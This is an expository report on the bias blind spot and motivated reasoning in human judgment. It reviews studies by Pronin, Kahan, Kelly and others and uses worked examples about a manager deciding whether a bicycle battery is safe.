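# The bias blind spot and whether intelligence protects experts and leaders from motivated reasoning

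## What bias, motivated reasoning and the bias blind spot are

The bias blind spot is the tendency to rate oneself as less subject to bias than other people. Pronin, Lin and Ross introduced the term in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). Psychologists have asked whether intelligence or expertise makes people less biased, more aware of their own bias, or only better at defending what they already want to believe. The answer matters most where a few people, such as executives, officials and senior researchers, decide for many others.

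Suppose a manager at a company that makes electric bicycles has to decide whether a new battery is safe enough to sell. She gets a bonus if it ships by the end of the quarter. She receives two test reports and skims the one that clears the battery. In the other test, a few batteries overheated, so she reads that report line by line, notices that the laboratory used an old charger, and decides that the result doesn't count. She approves the battery. If someone asks her whether the bonus influenced her decision, she says no and believes it, because she remembers looking at the evidence. She is less sure that a colleague with the same bonus would be unaffected by it.

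### Bias

Bias is a systematic departure of judgment, in a predictable direction, from a stated standard of accuracy or consistency. One decision is not enough to show it, so that story doesn't prove that the manager is biased. The old charger may really have spoiled the test.

Psychologists have used the word much more loosely than that. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, found it applied to selective attention, to unfair preference, to systematic inaccuracy and sometimes to plain error. They recommend the discipline of the statistical definition:

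bias = average estimate − true value

Suppose 5 in 100 batteries of a certain type develop a fault, and a manager always estimates 4 in 100. Her bias is −1 percentage point. Her colleague estimates 2 half the time and 8 the other half, so his average is exactly right and his bias is zero. His estimates are still less accurate by the usual measure, the mean squared error, which equals the bias squared plus the variance (the spread of the estimates around their own average). It is 1 for her and 9 for him. A less biased judge can therefore be less accurate, and Hahn and Harris want anyone who alleges a harmful bias to show that the error persists on average across a wide range of cases and that it does some harm.

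Often nobody knows the true value, so researchers check for consistency instead. They ask whether the manager would have objected to the old charger if the same laboratory had cleared the battery. If not, she is applying two standards to one method. This is weaker evidence, because treating two reports differently doesn't by itself show that her beliefs about batteries are less accurate in the long run.

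Leaning towards one decision isn't always a fault either. If wrongly approving a dangerous battery is fifty times as bad as wrongly holding back a sound one, she should hold a battery back whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. She'll then reject many sound batteries even though she estimates the risk accurately. Hahn and Harris use decision theory to argue more generally that the best policy favours one decision when one mistake is worse than the other, or when one state of affairs is much more common than the other.

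### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard account, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argues that both work by affecting which memories, rules and methods people use on a problem. People with an accuracy goal choose the ones they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal choose the ones most likely to produce the answer they want.

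The manager wants the battery to be safe, so she might search her memory for reasons to think it is and recall a time when this laboratory made a mistake. She might combine that with something she knows about old chargers and form a new belief, that the overheating came from the test equipment. She would accept it because the case looks good enough to convince a neutral observer, without noticing that she had used only part of what she knows. If the company had paid her for catching faults, she might have remembered other things and built the opposite case just as sincerely. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from earlier researchers.

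On this account, people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable to them. If the laboratory repeats the test with a new charger and the batteries overheat again, the manager may run out of reasons to dismiss the result and have to accept it.

Kunda argues that wanting to be right helps people reason accurately only if they have a better method, recognise it as better and can recall it when they need it. Someone who trusts a bad method may use it more thoroughly when she tries harder to be right.

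The manager presumably has both goals at once, since a fire would be a disaster for her too. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a recent review, treats the strengths of the two goals as separate quantities that can both be high. In the broadest sense, all reasoning is motivated, because people always have some goal. Most researchers use the term in a narrower and more useful sense, for cases where the directional goal dominates.

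Directional goals can come from money, the wish to think well of oneself, or the wish to keep one's standing in a group defined by shared beliefs. Researchers call the last of these identity-protective cognition. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an unresolved debate about whether these sources are really different. A bonus might sway people only when it affects how they see themselves, for example as someone who ships good products on time, or the money alone might be enough.

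A more serious difficulty is that people tend to believe what they want to be true. The manager has worked on this battery for two years and has seen it pass dozens of tests. Anyone with that history would have good reason to look twice at a surprising report, whether or not a bonus was at stake. So when she reads the bad report more harshly, an observer can't tell whether the cause is her wish or her earlier evidence. Researchers can ask people separately what they believe and what they hope for, or have some of them grade a study's methods before they see its results. Even then, as Hutmacher and colleagues concede, people may believe something because they want it to be true, or want it to be true because they believe it.

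### Confirmation bias and myside bias

Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of a belief or hypothesis already held. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, explains that a person with this bias builds a one-sided case unwittingly, unlike a lawyer, who does so on purpose.

People can show confirmation bias even when they don't want a particular conclusion to be true. An engineer with no bonus at stake may suspect that a battery is sound, watch it pass a ten-minute bench test, and feel reassured. How much the result should reassure him depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a sound battery passes the test 99% of the time and a faulty one passes 95% of the time, the ratio is about 1.04 and he has learned almost nothing. His mistake is to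 consider only the 99%. Nickerson therefore counts both motivated and unmotivated forms of confirmation bias, and only the motivated form overlaps with motivated reasoning.

Hahn and Harris point out that in many realistic settings, looking for cases that fit a hypothesis is the more informative way to test it. People go wrong when they treat the result as stronger support than it is.

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate or produce arguments in a way that favours one's prior opinion. If the manager favours shipping and is asked to list the arguments for and against it, she may write down six for and two against, though she could think of more against if pressed. Nickerson treats this as one form of confirmation bias. Some psychologists use the term "myside bias" only for opinions that the person wants to be true, but the broader usage covers any opinion she holds, so evidence of myside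 bias is not necessarily evidence of motivated reasoning.

### The bias blind spot

The manager's remark about her colleague differs from everything so far because it expresses a belief about bias. Researchers measure such beliefs by describing a bias in neutral words and asking people how much they show it and how much others do. The entry *Bias blind spot* in an online inventory of such measures describes a version in which people rate themselves and the average American on 14 biases, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The blind-spot score is the rating of others minus the rating of oneself, averaged over the biases. For example, if someone gives others a 5 and herself a 3 on one bias, and gives both a 4 on another, the differences are 2 and 0, and the average is 1.

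A positive score doesn't show that a person is mistaken, because some people really are less biased than average. But the members of a group can't, on average, be less biased than their own group's average. Students who compare themselves with the average American, however, could be right as a group. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2006) notes that the gap can arise because people deny their own bias or because they exaggerate everybody else's.

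Pronin's explanations for the blind spot go beyond vanity. One is the introspection illusion, in which people trust introspection to reveal biases that work outside awareness. The manager checks her thoughts, finds no greed and concludes that the bonus had no effect. She can't inspect her colleague's thoughts, so she judges him by his incentives and behaviour. Another is naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are, so those who disagree must be biased or uninformed. If the colleague wants to delay the launch, she may suspect that he has something to gain.

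Overconfidence is a separate problem of calibration, the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If the manager says she is 90% sure about each of twenty batteries but is right about only fourteen, she is right 70% of the time and overconfident. If three of her six mistakes were holding back sound batteries and three were approving faulty ones, they would not suggest that she favours her bonus. A manager who admits that bonuses affect her judgment may still approve batteries she shouldn't.

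### Ability, disposition and expertise

In this research, "intelligence" usually means cognitive ability, measured by performance on reasoning tests such as verbal problems or matrix puzzles, where people find the missing figure in a pattern. Numeracy is the narrower skill of understanding and using quantitative information, and like cognitive ability, it refers to what people can do when they try.

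A thinking disposition concerns how people tend to think. The one that comes up most in this report is actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, note that researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires rather than by watching people reason. *The Ideological Turing Test* reproduces one item, "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", which people score higher for rejecting. Questionnaires are an awkward measure for this subject because people who misjudge their own bias could easily misjudge their own open-mindedness too.

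Expertise is trained and practised skill in one field. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, distinguish it from intelligence because it comes from experience, specifically experience with prompt, accurate feedback on a predictable task. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, also tie the quality of an expert's intuition to the predictability of the environment and the chance to learn its regularities. The manager may be excellent at estimating how many charges a battery will survive, because she gets test results within weeks. But twenty years in the industry may have taught her little about predicting rare fires, which happen years later, if at all. Her job title is the same for both tasks, which is one reason to judge expertise by reproducible performance rather than credentials.

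### Questions that people often run together

"Are intelligent people less biased?" can mean any of these:

- Does cognitive ability reduce ordinary reasoning errors, such as misreading what a ten-minute test shows, when the person has no stake in the answer?
- Does it reduce motivated reasoning, so that an abler manager treats the welcome and the unwelcome report more evenly?
- Does it reduce the belief that one is less biased than other people?
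- Does expertise do any of these things inside the expert's own field?

The answers to these questions can differ for the same person. A manager could get every probability right in a classroom exercise, look for flaws only in the report that threatens her bonus, and rate herself fairer than all her colleagues. Researchers who study the second question still disagree about it, and much of the confusion in popular accounts comes from treating evidence on one question as an answer to another.

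### How to read the numbers

A correlation, r, describes how closely two measures go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If r between reasoning scores and blind-spot scores is 0.2, people who reason better tend to rate themselves as less biased than others by a slightly larger margin. Squaring r gives the share of variation in one measure that goes along with the other, here 4%. A correlation doesn't show what causes what. It also tends to shrink when people in the sample have similar scores, as in a study of students at a selective university.

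A standardised difference, d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread within a group. Suppose managers with a bonus rate a battery's safety higher than managers without one, with d = 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average manager with a bonus gives a higher rating than about 69% of those without. At d = 0.2 the figure is 58%, and the two groups overlap almost completely.

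An interaction means that the size of one effect depends on something else. Here are invented safety ratings, out of 100, for the same battery:

| | No bonus | Bonus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning scores | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Higher reasoning scores | 55 | 75 | 20 |

Both rows average 65, so ability has no overall relation to the rating, but the bonus makes twice as much difference among the more able managers. Motivated numeracy, the hypothesis that more numerate people use their skill selectively, predicts the same kind of pattern, with political party in place of the bonus.

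Interactions are harder to estimate precisely than simple effects. With equal numbers of people in the four cells, and similar spread in each, the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is twice the margin on the overall effect of the bonus. A small study can easily miss a real interaction or find one by chance. Hahn and Harris also warn that researchers who find an effect in only some conditions may attribute this to whatever differs between the conditions. Without a theory of why the conditions should produce different results, they may be defending an effect that doesn't exist.

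## Why intelligence might reduce bias, leave it unchanged or increase it

Suppose the manager at the bicycle company is unusually good at reasoning tests. Psychologists and other researchers have offered four main accounts of how this should affect her judgment of the battery, which differ even on the direction of the effect.

### Reflection, and what prompts it

Dual-process accounts distinguish fast, effortless intuition, often called System 1, from slow, deliberate reasoning, or System 2. On these accounts, many biases are intuitive errors that System 2 failed to correct. Suppose one laboratory finds that 6 of 600 type A batteries overheat, and another finds that 3 of 100 type B batteries do. A manager who compares only the 6 and the 3 will think type B is safer, although its rate of overheating is 3% and type A's is 1%. To avoid this error, she has to doubt her first impression and then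 work out the rates. People with more cognitive ability should do both more often, and so make fewer errors of this kind.

The same idea can explain public disputes about science. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, the law professor Dan Kahan and several colleagues call this explanation the "science comprehension thesis". According to the thesis, people disagree about matters like climate change because many of them can't follow the evidence and fall back on gut feeling. If the thesis is right, opposing partisans should disagree less the more numerate they are.

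The psychologist Keith Stanovich agrees that ability helps people override a first response, but thinks they use it for this only when something prompts them to. Researchers might give people the argument that all things that are smoked are good for the health, cigarettes are smoked, and therefore cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. The researchers tell people to assume that the premises are true, and people with more ability are better at setting aside what they know about cigarettes. But if someone is asked to write down arguments for and against making students pay the full cost of university, nobody tells her to set her opinion aside, and a lopsided list doesn't feel like a mistake. She may be quite capable of being even-handed but not realize that she needs to make the effort.

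People rarely get such instructions outside a courtroom, so Stanovich expects myside bias to be almost unrelated to ability in everyday life. Many of the correlations he and his colleagues have measured between the two are close to zero. His account also implies that if the company told its managers to grade both battery reports as though they had no stake in the result, the more able ones should benefit more.

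### Skill in the service of a group

Kahan himself attributes public disputes to identity-protective cognition. Some factual claims have become signs of group membership, as the denial of climate change has in some conservative American groups, and a member who stops endorsing such a claim may suffer for it. As Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) describe the theory in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, people unconsciously give evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits their group. The theory leads to the motivated numeracy hypothesis that the gap between the parties should be widest among the most numerate, which directly contradicts the science comprehension thesis.

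Kahan argues that this kind of reasoning can be rational for the individual. For example, a voter might live in a town where nearly everyone rejects the scientific consensus on climate change. Her own votes and purchases are too small to affect the climate or any policy, so a false belief does her almost no harm. If she accepts the consensus, she may lose her friends' trust and perhaps her job. But if millions of voters reason this way, they may all end up with a policy that harms them.

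Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that this is practical rationality, meaning that the belief serves her interests even though it doesn't fit the evidence. They also doubt that protecting one's identity always serves a person's interests, since some people risked their lives by refusing a covid vaccine to stay in line with their group. And the argument assumes that the believer has no influence over the outcome. A manager who approves a battery decides whether customers will use it, so a false belief about its safety can be very expensive, whatever her colleagues think of her.

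It is also unclear whether numeracy would widen the gap through motivated reasoning. In the example with 6 overheating batteries of type A and 3 of type B, a numerate manager who wants type B to be safer likes what she sees at first glance and stops there. If she wants type A to be safer, the first glance bothers her, so she works out the rates and gets the right answer. In neither case has she knowingly or unknowingly marked down evidence that she understood. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre think that Kahan's team actually describes this process, and that it involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". If they are right, a wider gap among numerate people would be weaker support for identity-protective cognition than Kahan believes, and several later studies failed to find a wider gap anyway.

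Some of this disagreement is about how to define motivated reasoning. Kahan defines it as a distortion in how people assess information. Kunda's broader account also covers choosing a method because of the answer it is likely to give, which seems to include checking only the unwelcome results. The manager's remaining errors will favor her wishes under either definition, because she catches only the errors that go against them.

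### Reasoning as a means of persuasion

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, both to convince others and to judge what they say. Someone who looks only for reasons on her own side makes a poor scientist but a decent advocate. She doesn't need to think of objections herself, because the people she is arguing with will supply them. So Mercier and Sperber expect people to be one-sided and rather lazy when they produce arguments, and more demanding when they evaluate someone else's.

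On this theory, a more able manager will probably find more reasons for whatever she already thinks. If nobody challenges her, she could become more confident than a less able colleague who started with the same opinion. She doesn't need a financial or partisan motive, because the theory applies to any opinion she wants to defend. But ability should also help her recognise a good objection, so it may improve her accuracy more in a meeting with people who disagree than when she is alone.

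The predictions differ most clearly in how the gap between people's treatment of welcome and unwelcome evidence should change with ability:

| Account | What ability provides | Expected gap among abler people |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-process | Correction of intuitive errors | Smaller |
| Stanovich | The capacity to set an opinion aside, seldom used without a prompt | About the same, or smaller after a clear warning |
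| Kahan | Skill in defending the group's beliefs | Larger on issues that divide groups |
| Mercier and Sperber | More arguments for one's own side | Larger when people reason alone, smaller when opponents answer them |

More than one of these could be true, since a person might correct her arithmetic when nothing is at stake and still argue one-sidedly about politics.

More intelligent people might rate themselves as less biased than others because they are. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) call this the cognitive sophistication hypothesis in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. If the blind spot comes mainly from the introspection illusion, intelligence shouldn't reduce it much, because more intelligent people can't see their own biases any more easily.

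### When distrust of an unwelcome study is sound

Researchers usually test these theories by looking at whether people judge a study more harshly when they dislike its result. But an unbiased person might do the same, as in the case of the manager with long experience of her battery.

Suppose a reader gives some claim, H, a probability of 0.9. She knows that half of the studies in this field are sound and report the truth 90% of the time. The other half are unsound and report at random, so they come out against H half the time whether or not it is true. She then reads a study that reports against H. To see what she should think, imagine 1,000 claims in which she has the same confidence, with one study of each:

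| | Studies | Studies reporting against H |
|---|---|---|
| H true, study sound | 450 | 45 |
| H true, study unsound | 450 | 225 |
| H false, study sound | 50 | 45 |
| H false, study unsound | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 |

Her study is one of the 340. H is true in 270 of those cases, so her belief in H should fall from 0.90 to about 0.79. Ninety of the 340 studies are sound, so her belief that this one is sound should fall from 0.50 to about 0.26. If the study had supported H, her belief that it was sound should have risen to about 0.62, by the same arithmetic.

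A second reader starts with no opinion and gives H a probability of 0.50. After he reads the study against H, his belief in H falls to 0.30, but he still puts the probability that the study is sound at 0.50. He learns nothing about the study's quality from the result because he had no reason to expect either answer.

So if a researcher asked the first reader to rate both kinds of study, the reader would rate the one she agreed with 36 percentage points higher. This would look just like myside bias, even though the reader had followed the rules of probability exactly. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Jonathan Koehler (1993) argued more generally that scientists can be justified in judging a study partly by whether it agrees with what they already believe.

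Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp (2014), in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, went further and described situations in which two people can both reason correctly from the same evidence and move in opposite directions. In a simple case, two readers each give a hypothesis H a probability of 0.5, and both know that a laboratory reports either the truth 90% of the time or the opposite 90% of the time. One reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the laboratory is the truthful kind, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. When the laboratory reports against H, the first reader's belief in H falls to 0.26 and the second reader's rises to 0.74.

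These results don't excuse every reader who dismisses a contrary study. In the original example, the reader who began at 0.9 still had to come down to 0.79. If she stays at 0.9, she has ignored evidence. More subtly, she might decide that the study has only a 0.26 chance of being sound, then repeat the calculation from 0.9 with that lower figure and end up at about 0.85. She would then have used her prior belief twice, once to mark down the study and again to limit how much it changed her belief in H. She could easily do this without noticing, and it could look like careful reading.

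If she put H at 0.9 because she wanted to believe it, her conclusion will be biased even if every later step is correct. Kahan thinks that loyalty to a group often produces both the prior belief and the harsh treatment of contrary evidence. But as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note, an experiment that varies only whether a result suits someone's party can't separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of prior belief.

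The gap between people's ratings of favourable and contrary studies would widen with ability if abler people held their political opinions more firmly, perhaps because they had read more about them. This would happen even if nobody were protecting an identity. A reader who begins with 0.99 confidence in her opinion should give a contrary study only a 0.18 chance of being sound, and the gap between her ratings grows from 36 points to 46.

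### Whether it is reasonable to think others more biased

On the blind spot, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that consistency often requires you to think that the people who disagree with you are more biased than you are, even though this seems arrogant.

In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. He compares a biased person to an archer with a flaw in his form that makes him miss low and to the left, rather than in all directions. His definition extends the statistical one to departures from moral norms and norms of rational choice.

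Suppose the manager estimates that 1 in 100 batteries of each of ten models will develop a fault, and her colleague estimates 3 in 100 for each. If they differed about a single model, she could put it down to random error. But if she believes all ten of her own figures, she has to believe that all ten of his are too high, which makes him biased by Kelly's definition. She can conclude this without knowing anything about his motives or how he reached his estimates, and he has to conclude the same about her. Kelly thinks this is why people accused of bias so often reply that the accuser is the biased one.

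The argument also explains why she doesn't see the bias in herself. If she thought her figures were too low, she would raise them. She can admit that her estimates last year were biased, or that some of her present opinions probably are, but she can't easily hold a particular estimate and also think that bias has made it too low. When she checks her estimates against the truth as she sees it, they will always match. In a later paper, *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2023), Kelly claims that introspection is therefore necessarily unreliable, and that "even God could not have made us" able to detect our own biases reliably by introspection. In his replies to critics, *In defense of bias* (2025), he acknowledges that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

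Kelly believes that this explains the blind spot better than the psychologists' hypotheses do. The explanation works well for disagreements about a particular subject, but it seems less suited to the questionnaires, in which a student compares herself with the average American on a list of biases and may not know what the average American thinks about any particular subject. Vanity and the introspection illusion could still explain much of the blind spot found in those questionnaires.

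Kelly's definition is also very broad. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people can make systematic mistakes without being biased. For example, someone may always make the same mistake in long division, and people who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were following the evidence they had. A basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and applies it the same way to both teams is incompetent, but most people wouldn't call him biased. The manager's colleague might likewise have good reasons for his high estimates, such as years of working with an unusually bad supplier. The manager would then be right to think that his figures are too high, but wrong to think that he is unreasonable or has something to gain.

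Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when people may use an opponent's supposed bias as a reason to discount what the opponent says. Ballantyne argues that people can't infer bias just because they believe they are right and the opponent is as clever and well informed as they are. That reasoning would let anyone dismiss any opponent, including one who knew far more. Inferring bias is sometimes fair when someone refuses to accept overwhelming evidence, as clever members of the Flat Earth Society do, but few serious disagreements involve evidence that strong.

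A more promising approach is to point to something that tends to distort judgment. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played better than Aksel, and the man next to you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably give his opinion less weight without assuming that you are right about the music. But if he is also a professional judge of such contests and has trained himself not to favour his own students, being Aksel's father may not have affected his verdict. Ballantyne argues that people seldom look for such facts about their opponents because they already expect to find bias. People may also have the same sort of bias as their opponents, in which case the argument discredits both sides.

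Others reason that they know they are unbiased, so their opponent must be at fault. Ballantyne cites the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who wrote that he had more self-knowledge than many other academics and could therefore partly discount their disagreement. Research on the blind spot makes this reasoning hard to defend, since most people would say something similar whether or not it was true.

Ballantyne compares the problem to hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs a pilot's reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed. A pilot who knows that she may be hypoxic shouldn't trust her calculation of the remaining fuel just because it looks right when she repeats it. Even if she is good at arithmetic, she needs an oxygen detector or some other check that altitude doesn't affect. People who know about the blind spot are in a similar position, and Ballantyne concludes that they should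 often be less confident in their controversial opinions.

Kelly and Ballantyne disagree less than it first appears. Kelly's point is that the manager can't keep her ten estimates and deny that her colleague's are all too high. But she can't use his supposed bias as a reason to keep them, because she inferred it from those same estimates. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related objection to Kelly's suggestion that a person who is in fact unbiased is in a stronger position to resist doubt. The reviewer's example is a man who has a perfect inner sense of north but no evidence that he has it. He will be right whenever he points north blindfolded, but the reviewer thinks he is no more rational than someone who guesses correctly.

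A clear conflict of interest can still be good evidence of bias, and Ballantyne accepts that people may discount the views of Aksel's father or a climate scientist paid by the oil industry. For harder cases, he suggests recusal. An editor with a personal connection to an author can hand the paper to someone else without working out whether the connection has affected her judgment. Ballantyne adds that people may misjudge when to step aside, so they might sometimes need to follow a good method instead of deciding for themselves.

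## Ratings of one's own bias and other people's

On questionnaires, most people rate themselves as less biased than the people they are compared with. Researchers have reproduced this result many times, but a rating only shows what someone believes about bias. Researchers still have to find out whether that belief is mistaken and where it comes from.

### The original studies

The 2002 paper by Pronin and colleagues begins with three surveys. In the first, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure. The descriptions used the words "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". The students rated how much they and the average American showed each bias, on a scale from 1 to 9. The mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American, and they rated themselves lower on all eight.

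Because Stanford students might really reason better than the average American, the next year the researchers asked 30 students in the same seminar to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 5.05 for themselves against 5.85 for their classmates, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. This survey also asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is the habit of underestimating how long one's own work will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these three, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Pronin and colleagues think this is because people notice these failings in themselves. A student knows when she has put off an essay for three weeks, but she has no similar sign that she has judged an attractive person too kindly.

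In the third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport compared themselves with the other people flying that day. They too claimed to be less prone to the eight biases, but they did not claim to be less prone to procrastination, stage fright or the planning fallacy.

In the second study, 91 Stanford students rated themselves against other Stanford students on three good qualities, including objectivity, and three bad ones, including selfishness. Seventy-nine of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read about the better-than-average effect, including the statement that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves better than average on qualities they value. Next, they estimated how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, 19 (24%) thought these measures would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Another 63% said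 their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

These students were not obviously being unreasonable. Each had just given her best estimate, and as Kelly argues about particular judgments in general, she could hardly hold it and also think it too high. But the description gave her new information, which should have lowered her rating a little unless she had some reason to think herself an exception.

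The third study tried to produce a bias in the laboratory. Forty students, in pairs, took a fake test of "social intelligence", matching 18 photographs with 18 self-descriptions. The experimenter gave one member of each pair, picked at random, a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid. The students then read about people's tendency to think well of tests they do well on, and rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. In those 15 pairs, they rated the influence on their partners at an average of 4.30 out of 7 and the influence on themselves at 3.57.

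Almost all of that gap came from the high scorers, who gave themselves 3.67 and their complaining partners 5.00. The low scorers gave themselves 3.40 and their partners 3.60. The study had no pairs in which both students got the same score, so it can't show whether people see more bias in others generally or only in others who disagree with them. When the question was directly about a "self-protective" tendency, the gap was smaller and not significant. A low scorer with years of evidence that she understands people also has some legitimate reason to doubt the test.

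### The 14-item scale and the replications

Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a scale to measure each person's bias blind spot. Each of its 14 items describes one bias in a few sentences. The biases include the bandwagon effect (believing something because many others do), the ostrich effect (avoiding bad news) and escalation of commitment (making irrational decisions to justify earlier ones). People rate how much they and the average American show each bias, from 1 to 7. Subtracting the self-ratings from the ratings of the average American gives a score between −6 and 6.

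Subtracting people's ratings of their own bias from their ratings of other people's bias hides how high both ratings were. Someone who rates herself 1 and others 2 on every item gets the same score as someone who rates herself 6 and others 7, although the second person has admitted to a great deal of bias. This complicates any attempt to correlate the score with ability.

In the first of two experiments, Mandel and colleagues gave these items to 653 Canadians and Americans online, with each person answering seven of the 14. On average, participants rated the average survey respondent 4.73 and themselves 4.20, a gap of 0.53 (d = 0.45). The gap appeared on every item. It was smallest for the halo effect, which is judging attractive people too favourably (d = 0.12), and largest for blaming victims of assault for what happened to them (d = 0.50). Participants still acknowledged some bias in themselves,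 since their average self-rating was slightly above the middle of the scale.

Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2002 work with larger samples in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*. They preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. The table shows the average ratings from their samples beside the earlier ones.

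| Study | People | Compared with | Scale | Self | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues, first survey | 24 Stanford students | Average American | 1–9 | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| Pronin and colleagues, second survey | 30 Stanford students | Average classmate | 1–9 | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, first sample | 45 Hong Kong students | Average student at their university | 1–9 | 5.60 | 6.35 |
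| Chandrashekar and colleagues, third sample | 621 Americans | Average American | 1–9 | 4.69 | 6.48 |
| Mandel and colleagues, first experiment | 653 Canadians and Americans | Average survey respondent | 1–7 | 4.20 | 4.73 |

The middle sample of the replication, 303 Americans, rated themselves 4.64 and others 5.78. Every group in the table rated others as more biased, but the size of the gap seems to depend on who the others are. The gap was about a tenth of the scale's length when people compared themselves with classmates, fellow students or fellow respondents, and about a fifth when they compared themselves with the average American. The samples differed in other ways too, so this is only a rough comparison.

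In their replication, Chandrashekar and colleagues reported a combined effect of d = 1.00, more than twice the 0.45 that Mandel and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from how d was calculated. Chandrashekar and colleagues divided the average gap by the spread of people's individual gaps, a method that would give about 0.54 for Mandel's experiment.

In both American samples, people also rated themselves as less prone than others to procrastination, stage fright and the planning fallacy, by 0.52 points in one sample and 0.73 in the other. The 2002 survey didn't find this gap, probably because its sample was too small. The gap for biases was still clearly larger, at 1.15 and 1.80 points.

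The replication also repeated the question about objective measures. Only 21% of the Hong Kong students and 18% of the Americans said that such measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, as did 19% of participants in Mandel's first experiment. Unlike the 24% in the original study, these percentages include people who hadn't rated themselves above average, some of whom had no inflated rating to correct.

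The bias blind spot begins in childhood and appears across cultures, according to *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, a review in Current Directions in Psychological Science.

### Why a group can be wrong when nobody in particular is

In the second study, 79 of the 91 Stanford students claimed to be better than average. If the group was a fair cross-section of Stanford, only about half of them, or 46, could be in the better half, so at least 33 were mistaken. After reading about the effect, 60 of the 79 stood by their ratings or raised them. Even if those 60 included all 46 of the better students, the other 14 stood by or raised ratings that were wrong.

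But the ratings don't identify the 14, because a considerate student and a self-deceived one would tick the same box. Similarly, any one of the 653 people in Mandel's experiment who rated herself two points below the average respondent might have been right.

Even the conclusion about the group holds only if everyone uses the same standard. People tend to define a good quality by their own version of it. One student may think being considerate means remembering birthdays, another that it means not talking during films, and each could be above average by her own definition.

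This limits the use of an individual's blind-spot score. If the manager at the bicycle company says that a bonus would affect her colleagues more than it affects her, her answer is typical, and the people who give it can't all be right. To find out whether she is wrong, her employer would have to look at how she treats the test reports.

### Looking inward for signs of bias

If the introspection illusion causes the blind spot, people should be most confident of their objectivity just after making a judgment, when the thoughts they would search for signs of bias are still fresh. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) tested this prediction in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*.

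Researchers divided 99 Cornell students into four groups. The first group estimated how likely they were, compared with other students, to experience six events, such as getting an attractive job offer before graduating or developing lung cancer, and then judged how much wishful thinking had affected their predictions. The second group made no predictions, but judged how much wishful thinking would affect the sort they would generally make about themselves. The third group judged another student's predictions, and the fourth judged the average student's. The students who had just made predictions saw the least bias.

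Students who rated someone else's predictions saw more bias the further those predictions were from what people expect a typical student to say (r = 0.45). Among students who rated their own predictions, the correlation was −0.01. Students seem to have compared other people's predictions with that expectation, but not their own, though both correlations are very imprecise because each group had only about 25 students.

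In a second experiment, 127 students considered ratings of their own or someone else's intelligence, ethics and likeability, and also reported how they had decided whether bias was present. On a scale from 1 to 9, they reported "getting inside" the person's head more when the ratings were about themselves (5.38 against 4.39), and relying on theories of how people behave more when the ratings were about someone else (5.74 against 4.60).

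Pronin and Kugler (2007) more directly separated people's thoughts from their behavior as evidence of bias. Pronin's (2009) chapter *The Introspection Illusion* describes the experiment, in which everyone who took a social intelligence test was told they had done badly. The test-takers recorded themselves talking about the test's validity, rated it, and judged whether their score had biased the rating. Observers saw the score and the rating, and half of them also heard the recording. The observers attributed more bias to test-takers who rated the test more harshly (r = 0.48). The test-takers' judgments of their own bias were only weakly related to how harsh they had been (r = 0.17).

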